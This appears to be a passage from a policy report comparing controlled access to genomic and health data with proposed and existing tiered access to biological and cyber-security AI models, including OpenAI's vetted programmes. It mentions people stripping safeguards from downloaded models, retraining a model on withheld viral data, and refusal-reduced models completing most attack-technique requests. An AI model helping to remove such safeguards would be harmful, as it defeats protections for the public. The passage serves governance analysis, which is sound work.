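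British and Canadian services have published their approval times. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* covers 42 cohorts (long-term studies of groups of people), each with its own access rules. *Population Data BC* describes a service that links health records in British Columbia. *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers* gives the Netherlands Cancer Institute's estimate. *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* reports the longest waits; its research team requested 86 datasets and obtained 76.

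| Data and year of figure | Evidence | What the clock covers | Contract included? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dbGaP, 2017 | Archive's own average, no sample given | University's approval to committee's decision | No | 2 weeks |
| Dementias Platform UK, 2020 | Platform's own figures | Committee's response to an application | No | Median 28 days, mean 40 |
| Netherlands Cancer Institute, 2026 | Institute's estimate | Request to first response | No | 4 to 6 weeks |
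| Netherlands Cancer Institute, 2026 | Institute's estimate | Whole process | Yes | 4 to 6 months |
| dbGaP, 2014 | Survey of 80 users | Application to receipt of data | Yes | Under 3 months for 30 users, 3 to 4 months for another 30 |
| Tumour data from several archives, 2019 | One team's experience | Application to approval | Yes | 2 to 3 months, sometimes 6 |
| Population Data BC, 2020 | Service's own average, no sample given | Request to access | Yes | 4 to 6 months |
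| Controlled clinical trial data, 2025 | One team's experience | Request to receipt | Yes | Nearly 9 months to a year |

The dbGaP figure for 2017 and the Dementias Platform UK figure are roughly comparable, since both measure only the committee's time. They suggest that committees typically take two to four weeks. The Dementias Platform UK mean is well above its median, so a few applicants must have waited much longer than the rest. The platform closes a project if the cohort's committee has not answered within 200 days. If its average leaves those projects out, the true mean is higher. The Dutch figure for first response is less comparable because that response may be a question rather than a decision.

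The figures that include contracts are only roughly comparable. British Columbia's service has to gather approvals from several public bodies and link their records, while dbGaP's data are ready to download and its agreement is not negotiable. Clinical trial data took longest because applicants had to fill in several forms and then wait for legal departments to negotiate. The same team received 30 open datasets on the day it asked. One owner agreed almost immediately to share an open dataset but then took 241 days to find and send it.

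The Dutch estimate most clearly separates the time spent on committee review from the time spent on the contract. The institute expects to respond in four to six weeks and to finish in four to six months, so most of the wait comes after the first response. At Dementias Platform UK, researchers typically get access within 24 hours of returning a completed agreement if the data are already on the platform. How long they take to return the agreement depends largely on their university's lawyers.

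Many research papers state how long other scientists should expect to wait for the data, but these figures are promises rather than measured waiting times. *A blood- and brain-based EWAS of smoking* gives up to six weeks for Generation Scotland, a family health study, and about four weeks for the Lothian Birth Cohorts in Edinburgh, followed by a transfer agreement for the Lothian data. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* gives three to nine weeks for three large American studies held in dbGaP, where applicants must also submit a study proposal and get ethics approval. SAIL's 12-week estimate, mentioned earlier, covers the decision on a project. UK Biobank's 90-day limit applies only to signing its agreement, and the closure of its platform in April 2026 halted all new applications.

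In some countries, researchers can't easily tell whom to ask for access. A European cancer project described in *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* found different access procedures in each participating country and had to consult data owners, lawyers and public authorities to understand them. The dates that custodians record start later, so they don't include any time spent on this.

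Requirements also differ between universities that use the same archive. Of the dbGaP users in the 2014 survey, 16% needed approval from a full ethics board, 38% went through a quicker review, 20% received a waiver, and 15% worked at institutions that required no ethics approval.

### Inside the committees

Committees differ in how they handle and decide requests. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, found that 11% of committees let one member handle a request, while 37% involved the full committee. It also found that 41% required a unanimous decision, another 41% required a majority, and 15% left the decision to the chair alone.

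More than half of the committees received fewer than ten requests a month, but 17% received over 100. The job descriptions of 71% of members did not mention committee work. A committee of busy volunteers may meet only once a month, in which case applications wait an average of about 15 days before anyone discusses them. Adding meetings or letting one member approve simple cases would shorten that wait without new technology.

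### What secure computers cost

In October 2025, Wake Forest in North Carolina paused its medical researchers' access to dbGaP and NIH's other controlled repositories because its computers did not yet meet NIH's new security rules, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). More than 25 internal teams, with help from outside contractors, were evaluating and addressing the standard's 110 controls. They aimed to finish in January 2026 and no later than March, so researchers faced a gap of two to five months.

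Other universities stop the request before it reaches NIH. The University of California, San Diego's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests* warns researchers that the university's grants office cannot approve any request until their computing environment complies, and suggests that they may wish to wait before filling in the form. NIH's two-week average would not include this delay, because the request has not yet reached the committee.

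Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at UCSD who helps lead the ABCD Study, described the cost in published comments on NIH's draft Controlled-Access Data Policy. The university quoted her about $100,000 to set up an environment that met all 110 controls and about $80,000 a year to run it, which nobody had budgeted for. She wrote that setup typically takes 8 to 12 months.

NIH's own estimate of the burden looks much smaller because it counts only the time spent filling in forms. NIH (2026) puts the total at 9,784 hours a year for everyone who submits or requests data, worth about $524,000. UCSD's first-year bill alone would be about a third of that sum. NIH assumes that an investigator makes four requests a year, each taking 45 minutes for the application and 15 minutes for the renewal or closing report. That comes to four hours a year for the investigator and a little over three for her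 signing official.

The estimate was 158,776 hours when NIH last sought approval for the forms. NIH attributes the decrease since then to fewer applicants and a drop in requests per investigator from ten to four, so it doesn't show that the forms became 16 times quicker to complete. NIH also based the new estimate on only 4,430 requests a year, while GAO counted about 47,200 in fiscal 2023. GAO may have counted each dataset in an application separately and included more repositories. At 75 minutes per request, GAO's total would mean 59,000 hours for the applications alone.

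NIH has removed some paperwork. Its new request system lets collaborators at other universities join a single application instead of each filing an identical one. Investigators whose projects have not changed can file a simpler renewal.

The 142 comments on the draft policy also describe problems that faster forms would not solve. Laura Raffield of the University of North Carolina wrote that data often take years to become broadly available because dbGaP has long queues and difficult submission requirements. She also feared losing access to low-risk repositories of gene activity data if NIH applied the policy to them. A university compliance officer asked NIH to name someone who could help estimate costs for grant proposals.

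Tapert argues that the standard adds little safety, since NIH's data are already de-identified and its agreements forbid re-identification. That understates the value of security, because GAO's list of violations includes seven breaches, such as compromised servers, and agreements with researchers don't stop intruders. But she has a good case against applying the same 110 controls to every dataset. She proposes matching security to the sensitivity of the data and asks NIH to run a shared environment that many universities could use.

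### Who is left out

Security is mostly a fixed cost, so institutions with few users pay the most per user. If ten research groups shared an environment at UCSD's price, each would pay $8,000 a year to run it. A small college with one interested geneticist would pay the full $80,000, plus the cost of setting it up. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NIH that scientists in lower-resourced settings cannot easily meet the standard and that it "effectively prevents data sharing" for them.

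Universities in poorer countries face similar bills with smaller budgets. They may also lack the lawyers and administrators whom Learned and colleagues consider necessary to get through the process. A shared platform would spare them the cost of securing a local copy, but many still could not afford a fee of $55 a sample. NIH's ban on institutions in countries of concern excludes researchers in China and five other countries regardless of budget.

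Researchers without a well-known employer have a further disadvantage. The team that requested 86 clinical trial datasets thought its affiliation with a reputable university had probably helped. dbGaP requires applicants to have an account in NIH's grants system and an official who can sign for their institution, so an independent scientist usually cannot apply.

Published waiting times come from researchers who applied, and mostly from those who eventually got data. They exclude scientists who read the requirements and chose another topic, so the averages understate how much controlled access hinders research.

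### Approving people and institutions instead of projects

Most NIH-supported platforms require a dbGaP request for each project. NIH's All of Us research programme instead signs a single Data Use and Registration Agreement with the user's institution, as *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* explains. Users who have finished the programme's training and accepted its code of conduct can start new studies without committee approval.

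This removes the slowest steps from every project after the first, because the university's lawyers read the agreement only once and no committee has to meet. A researcher can test a new study idea the same week. Scientists at an institution that has not signed still have no access, however, so the first person there to ask may wait as long as she would have for dbGaP.

All of Us can work without project review because its participants joined one programme on common terms. The studies in dbGaP have different consent terms, so dbGaP cannot drop project review unless something else enforces those terms.

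The programme also cannot refuse a project before it starts, and relies instead on the public descriptions that users post. Prior review offers limited protection against applicants who misdescribe their work. NIH's committees approved all three of Bryan Pesta's requests because he described acceptable research, and a public description could have misled readers in the same way. A committee is more useful for catching honest applicants who have misunderstood the rules. Approving people rather than projects also makes a borrowed account more dangerous, because an All of Us account opens a whole tier of data, whereas the UK Biobank accounts used in the sales belonged to particular projects.

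All of Us offsets some of this risk by keeping its data on its own platform. An archive that used the same approval method but let users download files would lack that protection.

### Consent terms that software can read

Another approach still checks each project but has software do part of the checking. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard vocabulary of 25 terms for the data uses that participants have allowed. The vocabulary is called an ontology because it also records how its terms relate to one another.

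Some terms give a permission, such as "general research use", "health or medical or biomedical use" or "disease specific research". Others add a condition, such as "not-for-profit use only". The permissions form a hierarchy from broad to narrow. A researcher describes her project with the same terms, and the software finds a match if the dataset's permission is the same as her purpose or broader and she meets every condition. Someone studying asthma could use data labelled for general or health research, but not data labelled for diabetes research only.

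Some committees have read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, and others as excluding commercial purposes, whoever pursues them. A university scientist paid by a drug company might therefore get opposite answers from two committees holding data with the same wording. Shared definitions settle the meaning for new studies that write the terms into their consent forms. For older studies, someone must decide which label fits the original wording, and Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that people may decide differently.

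The Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts, built software called the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) that uses these terms to suggest a decision. *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) introduced it. Lawson and colleagues reported that the vocabulary could express about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets they examined. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) compared the software directly with the human committee and reported that they agreed on all 51 requests. Two of that paper's four co-authors work at the Broad.

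The software matched the committee on all 51 requests, which is encouraging, but it could still make many mistakes. If it disagreed with the committee on one request in 18, it would still have about a 5% chance of matching 51 in a row. A one-in-18 rate would mean about 2,600 disagreements among the 47,200 requests NIH received in a year. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also do not say how many requests the committee refused, and if it refused none, software that approved everything would have matched it perfectly.

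Software that matches a committee's decisions also repeats its errors. In four of NIH's early violations, restricted data were mistakenly labelled as available for any research. Software reading those labels would have approved the same improper requests faster. It would also have approved Pesta's requests, because his stated purposes fitted the data. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say a committee must also check that the researcher is qualified and that the project has its ethics approvals, and the consent terms cover neither.

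For these reasons, the Broad uses DUOS to advise committees, not to replace them. *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS*, from NIH's genome research institute (NHGRI), likewise describes a semi-automated system in which NIH committees keep oversight. Rahimzadeh and colleagues support such systems mainly because they think software could make outcomes fairer by treating equivalent requests alike, answering faster and keeping records that others can audit. They add that automation would free reviewers for difficult cases, such as applicants without an institution or research that might harm a community, but that nobody yet knows whether it would make people less willing to share their data.

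The vocabulary is less widely used than the total number of labelled datasets suggests. By February 2021 custodians had labelled more than 200,000 datasets, but 203,900 of them belonged to one Japanese network that counts every sample as a dataset. Custodians elsewhere had labelled about 2,500, including 1,021 at EGA, which now requires the labels on new submissions. Only 2.6% of researchers who applied for cancer data from Britain's Sanger Institute between April and October 2020 had used EGA's tool for searching by permitted use.

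Automated matching could not save much time where committees already answer within two to four weeks. The Treehouse team needed five to six months, so most of its wait would have remained even with an instant decision. The labels would help more if researchers used them before applying, to rule out data they could never get. The labels would not have shown that a file contained genomes instead of RNA, a problem that delayed the team by months.

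### Credentials that travel with the researcher

A researcher who applies to five archives may have to prove her identity and workplace five times. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* (2018) proposes separating this check from the decision on her project. A trusted body would confirm her identity and role once, and every participating archive would accept the result. Software or a committee would then only have to compare her request with the consent terms.

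The Passport standard, which Voisin and colleagues described in 2021, puts a similar idea into practice. It gives a researcher digital statements, called visas, that record facts such as her affiliation and the datasets she may use. But according to Lawson and colleagues, the standard was not yet connected to the consent vocabulary in 2021. Under the plan, a committee would approve a researcher for a class of uses, such as non-profit cancer research, and she would then automatically get access to every matching dataset, including future ones.

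A portable credential would cut waiting far more than a faster committee could, because one approval would cover many archives. A mistaken approval would also apply to all of them. In 2024 someone in China reportedly obtained ABCD data by pretending to work at an American university, and a portable credential issued on that claim would have worked at every archive that accepted such credentials. Revoking the credential would also take effect at all of them, which is an advantage over separate approvals. Archives would need to agree on how strictly to check people before they could safely rely on one another's checks.

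Consent labels and credentials do not remove the need for a contract, which often takes longer than committee review. Dementias Platform UK has made more progress on contracts by persuading 38 of its 42 cohorts to accept the same legal agreement, so a lawyer who has read it once can approve it again quickly. Its application process is less uniform, as 28 cohorts accept the platform's streamlined procedure and 13 treat an application through the platform as an initial enquiry.

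## Proposals and programmes for tiered access to AI in biology and security

In February 2026 a group of scientists and lawyers proposed rules, partly modelled on those for health records, that would restrict access to a small part of the new data on viruses. They had studied NIH's committees and wanted to avoid some of their faults. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a framework for access to biological AI tools. Both would take effect only if governments, funders or developers adopted them. OpenAI already decides who gets the fuller versions of its models for biology and computer security.

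### Five levels for biological data

The data proposal grew out of a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers there endorsed limits on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Axios reported that they had endorsed the proposal itself, but its authors claim only that they supported data controls in general. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for the proposal, and the workshop paper by Bloomfield and colleagues gives the details.

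The Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) run from 0 to 4, according to how much a dataset could help an AI model learn something dangerous. They are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern | None | Optional monitoring |
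| BDL-1 | General patterns in a broad group of viruses | Managed access | Usage logs, limits on how much a user can take, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How some animal viruses behave | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace a leaked copy |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people behave | Approved use | Trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

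Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to stay at BDL-0, open to everyone, and they would restrict only newly created data. This is practical because nobody can recall files that laboratories around the world have already copied, but developers could still train models on everything published before the rules begin.

The proposal is to control the data because developers' own precautions are easy to undo. The developers of two large biological models left much of the viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of its authors then trained one of these models further on the kind of data its developers had withheld, and its predictions improved. Leaving data out therefore gives no protection if others can get both the model and the data.

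They call their tiers hypotheses to test. The ranking assumes that a model learns most about a dangerous trait from data that record the trait directly. Some models already make useful predictions without such data, and the authors say they would have to revise the tiers if models became good at this.

Several of the proposed controls are also unproven. A thief can damage a hidden mark by editing the file, and a badly made decoy could mislead an honest scientist. Software that looks for unusual behaviour needs a good record of normal behaviour, or it will raise too many false alarms. In an archive with 10,000 users and one thief, software that wrongly flags 1% of honest users would raise about 100 false alarms for one true alarm.

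At the two highest levels, researchers would work inside trusted research environments. Staff checking outputs would look for dangerous biological sequences and instructions as well as personal information. Researchers could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. According to the National Academies, All of Us already applies this rule to every model built on its platform.

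Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY, SAIL and DNAnexus as evidence that closed environments work at scale. Two months after their paper appeared, someone offered for sale data that UK Biobank believes had left its platform, which DNAnexus runs. The platform had no output checks, so the case supports the paper's call for them, but manual checks would have needed so many staff that the claim about scale looks optimistic. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that these environments can handle very large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters or help from the biggest cloud companies.

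### Learning from NIH's mistakes

Bloomfield and colleagues base their enforcement plan on decades of US research oversight, including NIH's rules for genetic data, but propose four changes.

**Objective rules.** Some US policies ask scientists whether an experiment can be "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. The proposal for restricted data levels argues that such wording leads people to treat similar cases differently, yet it defines each restricted level as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. It acknowledges that much work remains, and would have experts specify the virus families, kinds of data and quantities that belong at each level. Until they do, committees would have to answer the same sort of vague question the proposal criticizes. Experience with consent terms suggests that even short phrases can be hard to apply consistently,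 since committees have disagreed about what "commercial use" means.

NIH pays for much of the research it oversees, and it leaves many decisions to committees at the universities it funds. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Lead researchers would classify their data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision. The board would handle the more worrying kinds of experiment itself. Most decisions would therefore still start with scientists and their institutions, and institutions can miss a lot, as Cleveland State did when it failed to question Bryan Pesta's requests.

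The National Academies describe a different complaint about NIH. Only federal employees sit on its dbGaP committees, and many academics disliked having no part in the decisions. A board of outside experts could address both complaints if its members had no stake in the research.

According to the proposal, NIH's committees can take months, some of their decisions seem arbitrary to scientists, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The proposal would guarantee a fast answer, without saying how fast, and let scientists appeal to an independent body. The case for independent appeals is strong, because NIH reviewed its own decision when Pesta challenged his three-year ban.

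The case for a deadline on committee decisions is weaker than it looks, because it is based on the Treehouse team's account of its search for tumour data, and slow committees did not cause much of that team's wait. A deadline would help applicants who wait much longer than average, but it would do little about delays caused by contracts.

NIH's biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that receive its funding, so a privately funded company can ignore them. Under the proposal, a law would cover all scientists, and agencies such as NIH would write the first version of the rules if Congress is slow to act. In the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed using grant conditions for this purpose and stressed American leadership, since most of the highest-tier data come from the United States. Other countries with large biology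 laboratories would eventually need similar rules, or researchers could produce and publish the data there.

Small laboratories could not afford to build closed environments with enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. Susan Tapert of the ABCD Study asked NIH for something similar.

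### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The data levels would limit what future models can learn, but not who can use existing models, which is the subject of NTI's framework. Carter and her co-author, Greg Butchello, first interviewed people who had managed access to biological data and tools, or had considered doing so. They then consulted 15 more experts and discussed a draft at a workshop in September 2025.

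They sort tools into four risk levels and distinguish two ways of sharing them. A developer can share the whole model, including its code, training data and weights, or keep the model on its own computers and let people query it through an application programming interface (API).

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
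| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The API column is more lenient because the developer keeps control of the model, while someone with a full copy can remove its safeguards and pass it on. An API also helps scientists who lack powerful computers or the skill to run a model themselves. Google DeepMind already lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but allows only academic and other non-commercial users to download the weights. Carter and Butchello point out that companies often have commercial reasons for such arrangements too.

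To choose a risk level, a developer considers how far the tool's abilities would help someone who wanted to cause harm. Three features push a tool higher:

- Its developers trained or tested it on new experimental data.
- It can produce designs unlike anything found in nature.
- It works across many kinds of organism.

A tool that predicts whether a protein will bind to another molecule would usually be at level 1. A full assessment would also consider how likely an attacker is to succeed, but few academic developers have the expertise for that, so these criteria are meant as a starting point.

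Suppose a vaccine researcher at a small institute in Ghana wants to download a tool. At level 2, the developer would confirm her email address or phone number and check that she belongs to a relevant institution, using the institution's website if its name is unfamiliar. At level 3, the developer would also check her government identity card or call her, and look for publications, conference talks or another sign that she is a working scientist. At level 4, it would ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant document, or contact a colleague who knows her plans.

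Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from companies that make DNA to order, which already screen their customers. For risky orders, those companies often also ask for a signature from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks for AI tools because the tools supply only information, not physical material.

The checks would make it harder for a stranger to get access under a false name. They would do less to stop someone who borrows an approved account, as apparently happened at two of the Chinese hospitals in the UK Biobank case. The paper had named UK Biobank's screening as a source of lessons three months before the sale. For tools behind an API, the developer would have to notice the intruder from the number or pattern of queries, and the paper describes these monitoring methods as underdeveloped.

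Checks on reputation also favour people at rich, established universities. The Ghanaian researcher may have few publications and work at an institute that developers in California don't know. Several interviewees asked for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. The authors agree that developers should accommodate such users, but they accept that decisions "will ultimately depend on the good-faith judgments" of whoever makes them. They recommend clear and consistent criteria, but don't propose a deadline for decisions or a right of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues offer researchers more protection on both points.

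Some interviewees also thought that scientists abroad might not trust a platform run by the US government enough to use it. One said that scientists might fear that giving their names would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation because of what they study. NIH's ban on institutions in six countries shows that a government can end foreign scientists' access at short notice.

Smaller organisations consulted for the paper described the cost of hosting, lawyers and staff to check users. A laboratory whose students leave every few years would struggle to keep a controlled-access service running. The paper calls for funders to pay for hosting and for shared platforms that would check users on behalf of many developers.

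Money may not be enough to persuade academics. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, notes that these committees reward scientists for publishing their code and model weights. It took years to persuade them to value open software, and the writer doubts that most would give similar credit for a restricted release. Carter and Butchello report that most journals and many funders also require open data and tools. A young researcher who followed the framework could therefore harm her career, which may help explain why so few biological tools have any safeguards.

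### Would data controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the same academic raised a more serious objection to the data levels, that the proposal might have put much of the early research on the new coronavirus in its two highest levels. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus infects cells. Moderna and BioNTech used this work to choose their vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

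Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw the problem and would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Their Science article suggests that expert panels decide on such exceptions. According to the blog post, however, a panel would have had to judge the danger in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and might not have met by then.

The exemption would work better if it took effect automatically, for example when health authorities confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people. A panel could then decide whether to restore the controls, so any delay would leave the data open. The drawback is that data researchers publish during an outbreak stay public afterwards. The exemption as written would also keep older data on related viruses restricted, though a team facing a new virus would want those too.

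The objection overstates the delay for some laboratories. Approved researchers would still have access to restricted data, so a vaccine company with an existing account could have started at once. A team that had never studied coronaviruses would have had to apply, and could have lost most of the two months before the pandemic declaration if its university took as long over the contract as universities often do for health data.

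### Can anyone pick out the dangerous data?

In 2025, before the data levels appeared, the National Academies questioned restrictions on data in general. They doubted that anyone can identify the dangerous data points in advance. They also argued that the best AI systems train first on enormous general datasets and specialise afterwards, so withholding large amounts of data would be more likely to hinder research. They considered such restrictions impractical, and preferred that federal agencies treat biological databases as strategic assets and make more AI training data public.

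The proposers reply that they would restrict only a narrow band of new data and let legitimate researchers use it. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because the Academies were mainly considering what happens when developers leave data out of training altogether. But it does not resolve the Academies' main doubt, which is whether anyone can tell which data matter. If nobody can, a board cannot write the objective rules that Bloomfield and colleagues want.

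In experiments by Maiwald, who also co-wrote the data-levels paper, leaving out viral proteins harmed predictions far more for HIV's family than for influenza's, which suggests that the choice of data matters a great deal. A rule that treated all viruses alike would restrict some data for almost no gain in safety, at least by that measure. Bloomfield and colleagues want more experiments that train models with and without particular datasets.

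Jassi Pannu, one of the proposers, told Axios that experts are bad at predicting what AI will be able to do, so society should try to prevent the worst outcomes even without knowing when they might happen. This is a fair argument for some precaution, but it doesn't help decide which data to restrict, since the same uncertainty could justify restricting almost any. Her stronger point is that some developers, having no expert guidance, guess and voluntarily leave viral data out of their models. A narrow official list might therefore restrict less data than developers now leave out.

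The Academies also doubt that All of Us is a good example for governing training data, because researchers cannot take their models off its platform. The data levels would impose the same limit on work with the most hazardous data. A vaccine laboratory that trained a useful model on such data could use it only on the platform where it was trained.

### OpenAI's programmes for security work

AI companies have begun to offer tiered access before rules have been agreed. Anthropic, which offers one model in versions called Mythos and Fable, and Google DeepMind both vet users who want certain capabilities, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI describes its own programmes in some detail.

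OpenAI's largest programme is for computer security, where defenders and criminals look for the same flaws. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was relying less on limiting what its models can do and more on checking who uses them. The company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams that passed its checks.

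OpenAI split the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins. Daybreak Red is for specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that separate software screens ordinary users' requests and that the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. Blue removes the screening software for models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but those models can still refuse requests. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less often.

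In OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced attack techniques, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, so Blue approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. The test did not measure how often Blue users are refused in the everyday work the tier is meant for. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that such refusals are a common complaint about AI models generally.

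OpenAI released its flagship model, Astra, with tighter limits in September because it judged that the model's hacking abilities had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A small group of testers got access to the model's full security capabilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but the company declined to name the organisations. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the staggered release frustrated users and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

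According to OpenAI, by the end of November Daybreak Red customers could use Astra with fewer refusals for security work. Blue users could do so only if their organisation also had Red approval. Astra kept its standard safeguards for everyone else. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, required Red approval for any request with reduced refusals.

OpenAI says individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, prove their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. Existing users had until 1 October to meet the account rules. A key is harder to steal remotely than a password or a texted code, although a user can still lend it to a colleague. Organisations apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security work and intended tasks. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely.

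Only approved businesses can get Red, apart from a few individual exceptions. This is stricter than in August, when OpenAI said that approved individuals could have either tier. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires a further approval on top of Red.

After approval, an organisation must still switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app each user must also turn it on. This is a sensible precaution against accidents because it keeps the extra capabilities from employees who don't need them. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access to customers.

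OpenAI says that approval is not automatic, even for paying customers. Its Daybreak help pages give no typical waiting time, refusal rate or number of approved users. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats the company's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but does not give the number in each tier. It also reports that some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download other companies' models and remove the safeguards. That argument depends on how good the downloadable models are, because refusing a vetted defender protects nobody if attackers can already get models nearly as capable as OpenAI's.

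### OpenAI's programmes for life scientists

OpenAI's offers to biologists differ in whom they serve and in what users get.

| Programme | Who may apply | What OpenAI considers | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | Public benefit, safety oversight, secure systems | A model specialised in life science |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, authority to apply, a purpose that fits the institution's mission | OpenAI's general models for biology research |
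| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with OpenAI contracts | Biosafety, security, intended use | More detailed answers on sensitive topics |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams building defences against disease | Public benefit | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind |

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is the most prominent of these programmes. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it opened in April to qualified business customers in the United States, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, and by 11 September eligible organisations anywhere could apply. The application form used during the preview, OpenAI's *Request access*, asked for a named person responsible for safety, a way to report misconduct and controls against misuse by staff. The person applying also had to pass a check of their government identity document. Organisations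 had to limit access to individuals with a defined need and withdraw it promptly when that need ended.

These conditions resemble the agreements that genomic archives sign with universities, because OpenAI makes an institution responsible for its own staff. A company with a compliance department can meet the conditions easily, but an independent scientist could not, just as independent scientists usually cannot apply to dbGaP.

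OpenAI's special access programme serves institutions whose work the company's ordinary safeguards would obstruct. According to *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved users get fuller answers on topics with both beneficial and harmful uses, but the models still block help with weapons. Customers request a form from their OpenAI account representative, so a laboratory without a representative may not learn how to apply.

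OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on 29 May (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). The programme sponsors developers' use of GPT-Rosalind to build tools such as early warning systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several early participants, including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also extended GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases and was then working on an Ebola outbreak.

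None of the four programmes states on its pages how long a decision takes or how many organisations it has approved or refused. By contrast, Dementias Platform UK publishes its median and mean response times, and NIH posts a description of every approved dbGaP project. A biologist deciding whether to apply to OpenAI has no such figures, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company treats similar applicants alike.

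Under the contract terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer may use the programme only for the research in its approved application and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same limit that NIH sets. False information on the form counts as a serious breach of contract. OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, and may change the terms by posting a new version on its website. The customer must also cover third-party claims arising from any use of its access that violates the terms.

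The terms include no appeal to an independent body, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider essential when a government agency makes such decisions. OpenAI is also not neutral. Fortune reports that the company regards sales to security teams as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to approve good customers, while its fear of a disaster gives it a reason to refuse doubtful ones. Organisations that OpenAI could not yet admit to the GPT-Rosalind preview learned from the form only that they might be eligible in future.

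## Which features would carry over to AI models, and which would not

OpenAI already makes institutions responsible for their users, much as genomic archives do. NTI studied how biological databases manage access before writing its framework. The table lists the main features of controlled access, how each has worked for data and how well it would suit AI models.

| Feature | Record in the data regimes | Fit with AI access |
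|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Keep out strangers, but colleagues lend accounts | Good, with the same weakness |
| An institution that signs | Universities can discipline staff, but independent scientists rarely qualify | Good for organisations, poor for individuals |
| Approval of each project | Works for a defined analysis, but misses false descriptions | Good for a narrow tool, poor for a general model |
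| Closed environment | Prevents careless leaks of whole files | Good for a hosted model, impossible once weights are public |
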